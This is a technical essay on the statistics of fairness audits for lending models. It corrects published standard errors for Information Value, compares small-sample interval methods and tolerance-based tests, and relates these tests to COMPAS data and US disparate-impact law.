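Information Value is Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(rᵢ/pᵢ). The logarithm is known in credit scoring as the weight of evidence of category i, and the difference in shares, rᵢ − pᵢ, is its weight in the sum. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) derive the standard error in three steps.

1. The weight of evidence equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' counts in the category, minus the logarithm of the ratio of the two group sizes. They treat the second logarithm as a constant.
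2. The logarithm of a ratio of two counts has a variance of approximately one over the first count plus one over the second.
3. They treat the categories as independent and the weights as constants, so they multiply each variance by the square of its weight and add up the results.

With n_ri and n_pi for the numbers of people from each group in category i, the formula is

SE(IV) = √( Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ)² × (1/n_ri + 1/n_pi) )

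Some of these simplifications are false but don't affect the standard error. One treats the ratio of group sizes as a constant. The logarithm of this ratio is the same in every category and the weights add up to zero, so any error in it cancels. Another treats the categories as independent, although the counts in each group must add up to the group's size. The correction for this dependence is proportional to the square of the sum of the weights, so it is also zero.

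Treating the weights as constants causes an error. The weights are differences between shares estimated from the same sample as the logarithms, so both are wrong in the same direction. When a sample exaggerates the difference between the groups in some category, it exaggerates both the weight and the logarithm, and IV multiplies the two.

When the two groups are similar, IV is approximately the sum of (rᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, so its relative error is about twice that of the differences. The area of a square works the same way. If someone measures the side 1% too long, the calculated area is about 2% too large, because the error enters through both the length and the width. Treating the width as known exactly would give an error of only 1%.

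### The delta method with varying weights

To include the variation in the weights, we take the slope of the whole product. With respect to rᵢ the slope is

Aᵢ = ln(rᵢ/pᵢ) + (rᵢ − pᵢ)/rᵢ

With respect to pᵢ it is −Bᵢ, where

Bᵢ = ln(rᵢ/pᵢ) + (rᵢ − pᵢ)/pᵢ

The logarithm in each slope comes from the change in the weight, and the fraction comes from the change in the weight of evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov's formula includes only the fractions. When rᵢ and pᵢ are close, the logarithm and the fraction are almost equal, so leaving out the logarithm roughly halves both the slope and the standard error.

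The two groups are separate samples, so the variance of IV is

Var(IV) = Var_r(A)/n_r + Var_p(B)/n_p

Here Var_r(A) is the variance of A across the reference group and equals Σ rᵢAᵢ² − (Σ rᵢAᵢ)². Var_p(B) is the variance of B across the protected group, given by the same formula with pᵢ and Bᵢ.

A calculator is enough to check the difference between the formulas, for example with two categories and 1,000 people in each group. If one group splits 0.5 to 0.5 across the categories and the other splits 0.6 to 0.4, the IV is 0.0405.

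| Category | r | p | ln(r/p) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.182 | −0.382 | −0.349 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.423 | 0.473 |

The variances of A and B are both 0.162. The standard error is therefore √(0.162/1,000 + 0.162/1,000) = 0.0180. The published formula gives √( 0.01 × (1/500 + 1/600) + 0.01 × (1/500 + 1/400) ) = 0.0090, which is half as large.

Another way to check the standard error, without slopes, is to shift one group's share and recalculate the IV. The groups' shares in the first category differ by 0.10, and the formula for a difference in rates gives a standard error of 0.022. Raising the share of 0.6 by 0.022 would give an IV of 0.061, and lowering it by 0.022 would give 0.024. These values differ from the original IV of 0.0405 by 0.020 and 0.016, which average about 0.018. A bootstrap should also give a standard error close to 0.018.

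For small disparities the corrected formula reduces to the approximation in the first table:

SE(IV) ≈ 2 × √( IV × (1/n_r + 1/n_p) )

This also gives 0.0180 in the two-category example. The published formula reduces to the same expression without the 2. The ratio of the corrected standard error to the published one is smaller when the disparity is large. It is about 1.8 for shares of 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.9 and 0.1, where the IV is 0.88.

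### Other formulas for the same quantity

The PyPI page for the FastWoe library now gives the corrected variance formula, which treats both the weights and the weights of evidence as estimates and reproduces the 0.0180. Burakov and Sudjianto printed the older formula again in an August 2026 article. They used FastWoe for the article's standard errors, so the intervals in its charts may come from either formula, depending on the version of the library.

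*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Information Value (IV)* (Rojas, Alvarez and Rojas, 2023) derived a variance for the estimated IV before the 2025 paper, which presents its standard errors for IV as the first of their kind. The earlier paper also set out to prove that the estimated IV is approximately normal in large samples. Its derivation lets the weights vary and allows for the dependence between categories. In its notation, the slope for each category is the difference between 1 + ln(p/q) and q/p. Squaring that difference should produce a cross term, but the paper's formula omits it. The formula therefore gives 0.0127 in the two-category example, which is too small by a factor of about 1.4.

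| Formula | SE in the two-category example |
|---|---|
| Sudjianto and Burakov, weights treated as constants | 0.0090 |
| Rojas and colleagues, cross term missing | 0.0127 |
| Full delta method, as in FastWoe's documentation | 0.0180 |

Sudjianto and Burakov also say they provide rigorous uncertainty estimates "for the first time" for the Population Stability Index (PSI). Banks use this index to check whether their current applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build a model. PSI has the same formula as IV but compares two time periods instead of two groups, so the correction applies to it too.

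Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that banks used fixed cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) without considering error rates, and set out to supply the missing theory. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, summarise a later result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard distribution for sums of squares, if the population has not changed. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, call the large-sample distribution well established and trace it to a 1978 edition of a book by Solomon Kullback.

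This chi-square result applies when the two distributions are identical. It can help an analyst decide whether any disparity exists, but it gives no standard error for an IV near a limit such as 0.05. The work of Rojas and colleagues is the closer predecessor for that purpose.

### What the correction changes

Sudjianto and Burakov do not say how they obtained the standard error of 0.0069 in their gender example. If they used their formula, the correct value is about 0.0138. The estimate of 0.066 is then 1.16 standard errors above the limit of 0.05 instead of 2.32. The confidence that the true IV exceeds the limit falls from about 99% to about 88%, which changes the result from a violation to a borderline case.

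With the 30% to 70% split in the paper's synthetic data, a standard error of 0.0069 would require about 6,600 people under the published formula and about 26,400 under the corrected one. The whole dataset has only 20,000 records, and 6,600 is about the size of a test set containing a third of them. This suggests that the 0.0069 came from the published formula, but it isn't proof, because the example may not use those data.

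The correction would also weaken the paper's result for the mortgage amount. The paper adjusts predictive IV and demographic IV by k standard errors each, and the ratio of the first to the second falls below 1 at 99% confidence (k = 2.58). If both standard errors should be twice as large, the ratio is already below 1 at only 80% confidence (k = 1.29).

For the lender's own IV of 0.020, the published formula gives a standard error of 0.0069, which happens to match the paper's example. The corrected standard error is 0.0137. This raises the upper bound from 0.031 to 0.042, so the model still passes a limit of 0.05 on this measure. However, the estimate is now only 1.4 standard errors above zero, and the lower bound is −0.003, although IV can't be negative. The normal approximation used for both bounds is therefore doubtful for a disparity this small.

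## When does the normal approximation give the wrong answer, and what can replace it?

The bounds in the compliance and violation tests are reliable only if the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true disparity and its standard error is close to the calculated one. The lender's gap in approval rates meets these conditions because all four of its counts are large, the smallest being the 258 approvals in the protected group. The conditions can fail when a group has few approvals or few refusals, or when the disparity measure can't be negative.

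### Groups with few approvals or refusals

Suppose a stricter lender knows that its model approves 10% of reference applicants, and audits 30 applicants from a protected group whose true approval rate is 5%. The true gap is 0.05, exactly at the limit, so a violation test at 95% confidence should flag the model in about 5% of samples, but it flags the model in 21%.

The false flags come from samples in which the model approves none of the 30, which happens with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The estimated gap is then 0.10. Because the observed approval rate p is zero, the estimated variance p(1 − p)/n is also zero, so the lower bound equals the estimate and the test declares a violation as if there were no sampling error. The correct standard error is 0.040, but calculating it requires the true approval rate.

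The bootstrap has the same fault, since resampling 30 refusals always gives 30 refusals. Ferrara and colleagues report such a case from the Adult census data, in a group of only two people. The formula and the bootstrap both gave a 95% interval from −0.204 to −0.192 for the difference between this group and everyone else. That interval is too narrow for a group of two, because its width reflects only the uncertainty about the thousands of people in the comparison group.

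### Absolute gaps and the largest gap among groups

An auditor who cares about gaps in either direction may record only the gap's absolute value. If the lender's model treated both groups alike, the signed estimates would average zero, but their absolute values would average about 0.019. This upward bias shrinks as the true gap grows. At a true gap of 0.05 it is only 0.0003, because only 2% of samples would give an estimate with the wrong sign.

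The bias is larger for the gap between the highest and lowest rates among several groups, because the auditor picks the two most extreme estimates. The table shows the average result for 2,000 applicants who all have a true approval rate of 0.50.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average largest gap (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.109 |
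| 20 | 100 | 0.187 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of differences among groups, including the largest gap, the average deviation from the mean and the variance of the groups' rates. In simulations of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overestimated the true differences.

On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so an auditor can estimate this bias and subtract it. If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.8, the amount to subtract is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032.

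This correction isn't enough for a bootstrap interval, because resampling adds sampling error a second time. The variance in the resamples averages about 0.0063, and subtracting 0.0032 leaves about half of it, even though the true variance is zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the error from both the original sampling and the resampling. In their simulation of this case, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance 0% of the time without a correction, 0% with one correction and 99.7% with both. When the groups really differed, the figures were 15.4%, 67.6% and 94.9%.

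They also trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, but the doubly corrected ones included it. The uncorrected result was weak evidence of a disparity, since a measured variance is positive unless every group has exactly the same rate.

The correction applies only to the variance. A lender whose policy limits the largest gap would have to restate it as a limit on the variance or compare the groups pair by pair.

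### Information Value when the groups are alike

Information Value (IV) is also never negative. When the two groups are identical, it follows the rescaled chi-squared distribution already mentioned for the Population Stability Index (PSI). *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), which uses PSI to check whether online experiments assign users at random, gives the scaling. In the notation for IV with B categories, the result is

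IV ≈ (1/n_r + 1/n_p) × χ²(B − 1)

Here χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, the sum of B − 1 squared standard normal variables, and its mean is B − 1. If the true IV is zero, a feature with ten categories and the lender's groups of 1,400 and 600 would have an average IV of 9 × 0.00238, or 0.021. About 5% of samples would exceed 0.040, and a little over 1% would exceed the limit of 0.05. With 22 categories, the average would reach 0.05.

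Sudjianto and Burakov warn that sampling noise can inflate IV when categories are very fine and contain few people, and they recommend checking statistical significance. However, to test whether IV is zero, they divide the estimated IV by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. That distribution can't be right when the true IV is zero, because half of it is negative and estimated IV never is.

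To see how the test behaves, we can combine the chi-squared result with the small-disparity formulas for the standard error. The ratio is the square root of the chi-squared variable with the published standard error, and half that with the corrected one, which is twice as large. The table shows how often each version would find a difference between identical groups if the analyst used the one-sided 5% cut-off of 1.645.

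| Categories | Published standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 29% |

Correcting the standard error does not fix the test, because the normal distribution still has the wrong shape. The chi-squared distribution gives a usable cut-off. The lender's IV of 0.020 comes from a feature with two categories, for which the 5% cut-off is 0.009. If the groups had equal approval rates, an IV of at least 0.020 would occur in only 0.4% of samples. For a feature with ten categories, the same value would be ordinary.

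An analyst can also find the cut-off by simulation. Du Pisanie and colleagues treat the original distribution as known, draw many samples from it, calculate PSI for each and take the value that 5% of them exceed. To compare two groups, the analyst should instead draw both samples from the pooled shares, because ignoring the sampling error in the lender's reference group would make the cut-off about 30% too low. Neither method works if a category is empty in one group, because IV is then infinite. The analyst has to merge categories first.

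The bias remains when the groups differ slightly. With ten categories, a true IV of 0.03 would produce estimates that average about 0.05. An analyst can remove most of the bias by subtracting (B − 1) × (1/n_r + 1/n_p) from the estimate.

The appropriate distribution for a test against a limit above zero is the non-central chi-squared, which describes the sum of squared normal variables with nonzero means. Potgieter and colleagues base their alternative to PSI on it, with cut-offs that depend on the sample size and the number of categories. For the lender's group sizes, ten categories and a true IV of exactly 0.05, this distribution implies that the ordinary violation test would flag about 11% of samples, even with the corrected standard error.

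### Exact tests

An exact test calculates probabilities from the counts instead of a bell curve. For the 30 applicants who were all refused, the lender would calculate the probability of zero approvals if the true approval rate were 0.05, the lowest that its policy allows. That probability is 21%, far above the 5% significance level, so the lender would not declare a violation.

The exact test has less power. Because counts are whole numbers, its false-flag rate is usually below 5% and can't be set to exactly 5%. The test can never flag this group of 30, because even zero approvals would not be extreme enough. The smallest group it could flag is 59 people, all refused. If the lender doesn't know the reference group's true rate, it must also allow for the least favourable value that rate could have, which makes the test even more conservative.

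### The Bayesian interval and the switch at 30

Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian interval for small groups. They divide people into four cells, approved and refused in the protected group and approved and refused among everyone else. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start from a flat prior on the four shares, known as a Dirichlet prior. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each cell.
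2. Combine the prior with the observed counts, which follow a multinomial distribution, and draw many sets of shares from the result.
3. Calculate the gap for each set. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval.

The imaginary people prevent an observed rate of zero from producing a variance of zero. They also influence the answer when there are few real people. The next table compares intervals for four groups in the Adult data. The informed prior uses the proportions in the model's training data.

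| Group size | Normal formula | Flat prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.236 to 0.037 |
| 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 | −0.196 to 0.052 |
| 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 | −0.179 to −0.123 |
| 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 | −0.138 to −0.113 |

For the group of two, whether a large advantage is plausible depends on the choice of prior. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the prior's influence vanishes in large groups, but their informed prior still moves the interval for the group of 1,522 people by more than 0.01.

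Their full procedure uses the normal formula if all four cells contain at least 30 people and the Bayesian interval otherwise. The rule depends on cell counts rather than group size, so a group of 1,000 people with 20 approvals would get the Bayesian interval. The lender, with at least 258 people in every cell, would use the normal formula.

To check the choice of 30, they counted the violations found in the Adult data with different switching points. There were 1,159 violations with a switching point of 1, 1,118 with 5, and 1,097 with 20, 30 or 40. The count stayed within one of 1,097 for switching points up to 1,000. An auditor could therefore use the Bayesian interval for much larger groups with little change in the results. The stable count shows that the two methods agree, but not that the flags are correct, because nobody knows the true disparities in these data.

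### The comparison with a fixed threshold of 0.1

Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a rule that flags any gap larger than 0.1 in either direction. They randomly split the Adult and COMPAS data 20 times, each time training a model on two-thirds of the records and auditing its predictions on the rest. They examined groups defined by race, age, sex and combinations of these.

The methods agreed in some groups. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the fixed threshold, but the intervals were too wide to exclude zero. In another, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the divisions of the data, while the interval test never showed a violation. In a large Adult group, the gap stayed under the threshold of 0.1, but the interval excluded zero. In other groups, the results of both methods changed from one division to the next.

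These comparisons illustrate the effect of group size but don't measure accuracy. The main paper shows only selected groups, and the 20 test sets overlap, so consistent verdicts across them are not independent confirmations. The two methods also apply different standards, since the test flags any gap it can distinguish from zero, however small.

They also tried a rule from earlier research that multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a threshold. For the lender, this gives 0.07 × 0.3, or 0.021. No single threshold on this product reproduced their test's results. The multiplication also makes even a severe disparity in a small group look minor.

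### The smallest groups in which a disparity can be shown

The Bayesian interval also has a limit, which explains why Ferrara and colleagues found a minimum of 35 people when the model refuses 90% of applicants. Suppose the refusal rate for everyone else is q and the model refuses all n members of a group. With a flat prior, the probability that the group's true refusal rate is no higher than q is qⁿ⁺¹. The 95% interval excludes equality only if this probability is below 2.5%. For q = 0.9, it first falls below 2.5% at n = 35.

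The same calculation gives the minimum for other refusal rates. In the last column, q + 0.05 replaces q, because the lender needs evidence of a gap larger than its limit.

| Refusal rate for everyone else | Smallest group that can show any gap | Smallest group that can show a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 70% | 10 | 12 |
| 80% | 16 | 22 |
| 90% | 35 | 71 |

These minimums assume that the model refuses every member of the group. Detecting a less extreme disparity takes a larger group. In a group of ten, for example, the model must refuse at least six people if it refuses 30% of people overall, and at least eight if it refuses 40%.

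### Empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood is the method behind the lower bounds in tolerance-based auditing, described earlier. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop it as a general way to compute intervals. The analyst picks a candidate value for the disparity and gives each person in the data a weight so that the weighted disparity equals that value. The weights should be as nearly equal as possible, and the less equal they have to be, the less plausible the candidate is. If p₁ to pₙ are the weights, the statistic is

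T = −2 × Σ ln(n × pᵢ)

In large samples, T at the true disparity follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval contains every candidate disparity for which T is at most 3.84.

Empirical likelihood needs no separate standard error, and its interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other. If the model approves one of 30 applicants, the normal formula gives a 95% interval for the approval rate from −0.031 to 0.098, which includes impossible negative rates. Empirical likelihood gives 0.002 to 0.139. But if the model approves none of the 30, no set of weights can produce an approval rate above zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero, as it does with the bootstrap.

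Tang and colleagues tested the method on simulated prediction errors, with 2,000 repetitions per setting. With 2,000 people in two groups, the 95% regions contained the true disparities 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a bootstrap method, and the calculations took about half a minute instead of 16.5 minutes. With ten groups, coverage was 94.1% for the method and 93.3% for the bootstrap, and the method saved much less time. A faster variant took about a second, but its coverage was only 91.3%, lower than the bootstrap's. The groups in these coverage tests had about 200 members or more, so the results provide little evidence about groups of a few dozen.

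The simulations compared each group with a known value. In practice that value is usually another group's rate, which is itself an estimate. Tang and colleagues state that the chi-squared result still holds when the analyst plugs in the estimate. But T does not account for the estimate's sampling error, and this matters in their analysis of COMPAS. They report that the precision of high-risk labels (the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffended) is higher for Black than for white defendants, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.058.

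ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data, counted 1,369 reoffenders among 2,174 Black defendants with such labels and 505 among 854 white defendants. The difference in reoffending rates is 0.038. Using only the Black group's sampling error gives an interval from 0.018 to 0.059, almost the same as the published one. Including the white group's sampling error widens the interval to between −0.0003 and 0.077, which includes zero.

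### Bernstein bounds

Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that an average of bounded quantities is far from its expected value. Unlike the other large-sample methods, it holds for any sample size and any shape of distribution. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, applies it to disparities:

P(|error| > t) ≤ 2 × exp( −n × t² / (2σ² + 2C × t / (3γ)) )

C is the largest cost one decision can have, which is 1 if a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. γ is the smaller group's share of the population, and σ² is the variance of one person's contribution to the estimate. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% interval.

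For the lender's gap of 0.07, the half-width is about 0.10, compared with 0.047 from the normal formula. The interval runs from −0.03 to 0.17, so the lender can't rule out a gap of zero. Ethayarajh's experiment also suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary. He treated ten genres of text as groups and compared how often human annotators disagreed about each one. Even with samples of 100, the 95% intervals contained the true difference 100% of the time.

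He also calculated that establishing bias would take 11,903 examples if a language system were five percentage points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. That is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose. The calculation assumes the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the system were wrong on every sentence. The normal formula gives only about 1,540 examples, even with error rates near one half, where the variance of a rate is greatest.

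The guarantee holds only if σ² is the true variance or an upper limit on it. An estimate from a small sample can be too low, as it was for the 30 refused applicants. The next table shows the lower 95% bound that each method gives for those applicants, with the reference rate known to be 0.10. The Bernstein bound uses the largest possible variance for an approval rate.

| Method | Lower bound on the gap | Violation of the 0.05 limit? |
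|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0.10 | yes |
| Bootstrap | 0.10 | yes |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.10 | yes |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.008 | no |
| Exact test | 0.005 | no |
| Bernstein bound | −0.16 | no |

The exact and Bayesian methods are therefore better for a small group with a count near zero. The Bernstein bound is safe but too wide to be very useful.

### Errors that no standard error measures

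All of these methods deal only with sampling error. Errors in the data themselves can remain at any sample size.

Lenders often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group. The analyst weights each person by this probability. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) points out that inaccurate probabilities bias the weighted estimate, and derives a plausible range for the bias in measures such as false positive rates.

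Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong gap. Suppose 800 of the lender's applicants live in a district where 60% of applicants belong to the protected group, and 1,200 live in one where 10% do, for the correct total of 600 protected applicants. In both districts, the model approves 50% of reference applicants and 43% of protected applicants. The overall approval rates are 45.8% in the first district and 49.3% in the second. Weighting these rates by the probabilities gives 46.5% for the protected group and 48.5% for the reference group, a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.07. With enough applicants, this model would pass the compliance test at any confidence level.

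Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, give a formula for this error, which depends on whether outcomes differ by true group among people with the same estimated probability. They consider a second estimate, the slope from a regression of the outcome on the probability. In the lender's example, approval rates differ by 0.035 between the districts and the probabilities differ by 0.5, so the slope is 0.035/0.5 = 0.07, the correct disparity. The slope overestimates the disparity if, within each group, people with a higher probability also have worse outcomes. When the difference by group at a given probability and the difference by probability within a group go in the same direction, the true disparity lies between the two estimates, apart from sampling error. The analyst can check the directions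 on a small subset of people whose group is known. On voter data, the resulting bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

An unrepresentative sample can cause an error just as large. If the lender's file omits paper applicants, who make up a quarter of all protected applicants and have an approval rate of 30%, the protected group's true rate is about 0.40 instead of 0.43. If the reference rate is unchanged, the true gap is 0.10. The standard error of 0.024 does not account for this error, and more data from the same file would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

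Wrong outcome labels can reverse a gap. In the invented repayment data, the model refused 188 protected applicants who would have repaid. If the lender wrongly assumed that 60 of them would default, the protected group's true positive rate would rise from 0.53 to 0.62, above the reference group's 0.60. The gap would change from 0.07 against the protected group to 0.02 in its favour, while the standard error would stay near 0.03. Past discrimination can also affect the records a model learns from. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of redlining, the denial of loans to certain neighbourhoods, which can lead a credit model to refuse minority applicants who would have repaid.

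## Should the test ask whether a disparity exists or whether it is too large?

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data contradict it strongly enough. In a fairness audit, the null hypothesis can be that the true disparity is zero, or that it is no larger than the threshold ε. The violation test uses the threshold, while many published methods and most American courts use zero. For the lender's 2,000 applicants, the two null hypotheses lead to different verdicts, and the four-fifths guideline leads to another.

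| Question | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap different from zero? | 0.07 / 0.024 = 2.9 standard errors, p = 0.004 | yes |
| Is the gap larger than 0.05? | (0.07 − 0.05) / 0.024 = 0.83 standard errors, p = 0.20 | not shown |
| Is the ratio of approval rates below four-fifths? | 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86 | no |

All three verdicts can be right at once. The test against zero checks whether a gap exists, not how large it is. The four-fifths comparison leaves out sampling error, and the 95% lower bound on the lender's ratio was 0.79, below the 0.8 threshold.

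### Testing against zero

A test against zero needs no threshold, so nobody has to explain why a gap of 0.04 is acceptable and a gap of 0.06 is not. It also does not exempt small gaps, which can affect many people. If 300,000 people from a protected group apply to a national lender, an approval-rate gap of 0.01 means 3,000 more refusals than at the reference group's rate.

True gaps are rarely exactly zero. Groups differ in income, age and credit history, and a model that uses any of these will usually approve them at slightly different rates. With enough data, a test of whether a disparity exists will detect even a trivial one. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim note that a significant result can reflect a large sample as much as discriminatory behaviour. They also warn that a dataset may be too small to reveal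 real discrimination.

The next table gives the chance that a test of each null hypothesis flags a model with a true gap of 0.02, which the lender's policy allows, and a model with a true gap of 0.08, which it doesn't. Both tests are one-sided with z = 1.645.

| Applicants | Gap 0.02, tested against 0 | Gap 0.02, tested against 0.05 | Gap 0.08, tested against 0 | Gap 0.08, tested against 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
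| 500 | 11% | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 21% | 0.2% | 95% | 34% |
| 8,000 | 50% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 32,000 | 95% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 32,000 applicants, the test against zero flags both models almost every time, so the lender can no longer tell from a flag which one breaks the policy. The test against 0.05 separates them almost perfectly. But with 500 applicants, it misses the worse model 85% of the time.

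### Testing against a tolerance

A test against ε is only as good as the reason for choosing ε. Tang and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on tolerance-based auditing, take the limit as given and say that it depends on the legal, ethical or practical context. But if the lender sets its limit after seeing its 95% bounds, it can choose whether its model passes. Those bounds are 0.030 and 0.110, so the model violates any limit below 0.030 and passes any limit of 0.110 or more. The limit therefore has to be fixed and justified beforehand.

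Publishing the bounds reduces the problem, because readers who disagree with the lender's limit can apply their own. A lower bound of 0.030 supports the claim that the gap is at least 0.030, whatever the limit. A test against zero is the special case of checking whether the lower bound is positive.

The null hypothesis must also cover the whole acceptable range, from zero to ε. A two-sided test of whether the disparity equals ε exactly will also reject models whose disparity is far below the limit. Tang and colleagues included such a test in their simulations for comparison. As the sample grew, it rejected nearly every model that was well within the tolerance.

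### How certification works

Tang and colleagues build their certification test by comparing two explanations of the data. One uses the best-fitting disparity between zero and ε, and the other uses the best-fitting disparity of any size from zero upwards. If L(D) is the empirical likelihood of a candidate disparity D, a measure of how well D fits the data, the statistic is

T = −2 × ln( largest L(D) for 0 ≤ D ≤ ε / largest L(D) for D ≥ 0 )

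When the estimated disparity d is within the tolerance ε, both explanations use d and T is zero. When d is above ε, the best acceptable explanation is a disparity of exactly ε, and T measures how much worse it fits the data than d does. In a large sample, T is then approximately ((d − ε) / SE)², the square of the distance between d and ε in standard errors.

The cut-off comes from the case where the true disparity is exactly ε. Half of all samples then give an estimate below ε, so T is zero. In the other half, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. To flag 5% of all samples, the test must flag 10% of this half, which gives a cut-off of 2.71. The square root of 2.71 is 1.645, so in large samples the procedure is the ordinary violation test. For the lender, T is about 0.83² = 0.69, far below the cut-off.

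If the analyst instead calculated the cut-off by assuming a true disparity of zero, a lender with 2,000 applicants would flag a model with a true gap of 0.05 about 66% of the time, even though its policy allows that gap. Assuming a true disparity of ε keeps false flags to 5% or less across the whole acceptable range.

The new method could still do better than the normal formula in small samples. Tang and colleagues simulated groups of 30 to 1,000 observations and compared the certification test with a one-sided t-test, which uses a standard error. When the data were strongly skewed, the certification test detected more violations than the t-test in the smaller samples. These simulations used continuous measurements, such as the size of a prediction error, rather than yes-or-no decisions like the lender's approvals.

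### How screening works

The screening tests for early warnings have four steps:

1. Split the audited group at random into two halves and pair each person in one half with a person in the other.
2. Take the difference between the outcomes in each pair. These differences average zero whatever the disparity is, and they supply a baseline statistic.
3. Take the sum of the outcomes in each pair, measured from the reference rate. These sums average twice the disparity. If they exceed twice ε at the 8% significance level, add a second statistic to the baseline.
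4. Raise an alert if the total exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% cut-off for a chi-squared variable.

The two versions of the test differ in the second statistic, which measures how far the sums are from twice ε in one version and from zero in the other. Measuring from zero gives a larger total. When the true disparity is exactly at the limit, the versions' formulas give alert rates of about 9% and 12.6%, respectively, in large samples.

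The violation test with a smaller z did better in the earlier comparison because the baseline triggers some alerts even when there is no disparity. A lender that wants early warnings can use that test instead. Tang and colleagues themselves say that nobody should read a screening alert as a formal finding.

### What the bound certifies in the COMPAS data

In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues asked whether the precision of high-risk labels was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. At 90% confidence, the certification method gave a lower bound on the difference of 2.51 percentage points, and the two screening methods gave 2.09 and 2.35.

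They therefore certify a violation with a tolerance of one point but not with a tolerance of three points, where neither screening method raises an alert. They report the same verdicts at 95% confidence. Since only ε changed, the example shows how much the result depends on it.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, had defended the tool by arguing that its high-risk labels were no less accurate for Black defendants. The positive lower bound supports that claim. It also means that, among defendants labelled high-risk, a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants did not reoffend. A certified violation shows only that a measure differs between groups by more than the tolerance. Deciding whether the difference harms a group, and which one, requires a separate judgement.

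The bound of 2.51 points, like the COMPAS interval discussed earlier, leaves out the sampling error in the white group's rate. Including that error lowers the 90% bound to 1.3 points and the 95% bound to 0.6. The disparity therefore exceeds the one-point tolerance at 90% confidence but not at 95%.

Tang and colleagues say their lower bound is stronger than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès obtained with a bootstrap at the same confidence level. A higher lower bound is an improvement only if it is still correct in 90% of samples, and theirs probably isn't.

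For Black men under 25, precision was at least 7.95 points higher than for white defendants. For white women under 25, it was at least 15.42 points below the overall average. Each bound has 90% confidence for its group alone, which is not enough when an auditor picks the most extreme results from many groups.

### Statistical and practical significance in American courts

American discrimination law distinguishes between intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. Raghavan and Kim describe three steps in an employment disparate-impact case. The plaintiff first presents evidence, usually statistical, that a practice disproportionately excludes a group. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying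 a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs.

The statistical tests belong to the first step, so passing or failing one does not settle whether the employer discriminated. The four-fifths guideline began as a way for federal agencies to set enforcement priorities, and courts have generally not treated it as decisive. Raghavan and Kim write that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

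Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the difference. A common version, the two-standard-deviation test, goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about jury selection in Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, so random selection would be expected to yield about 688 Mexican Americans among the 870 people summoned for grand juries, but only 339 were summoned. The standard deviation was about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make random selection doubtful.

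The lender can do the same calculation. Its model approved 958 of the 2,000 applicants. If it had distributed these approvals at random, the protected group would have received about 287, with a standard deviation of about 10. The group actually received 258, or 2.9 standard deviations fewer. This calculation is another form of the test against zero, which the lender fails.

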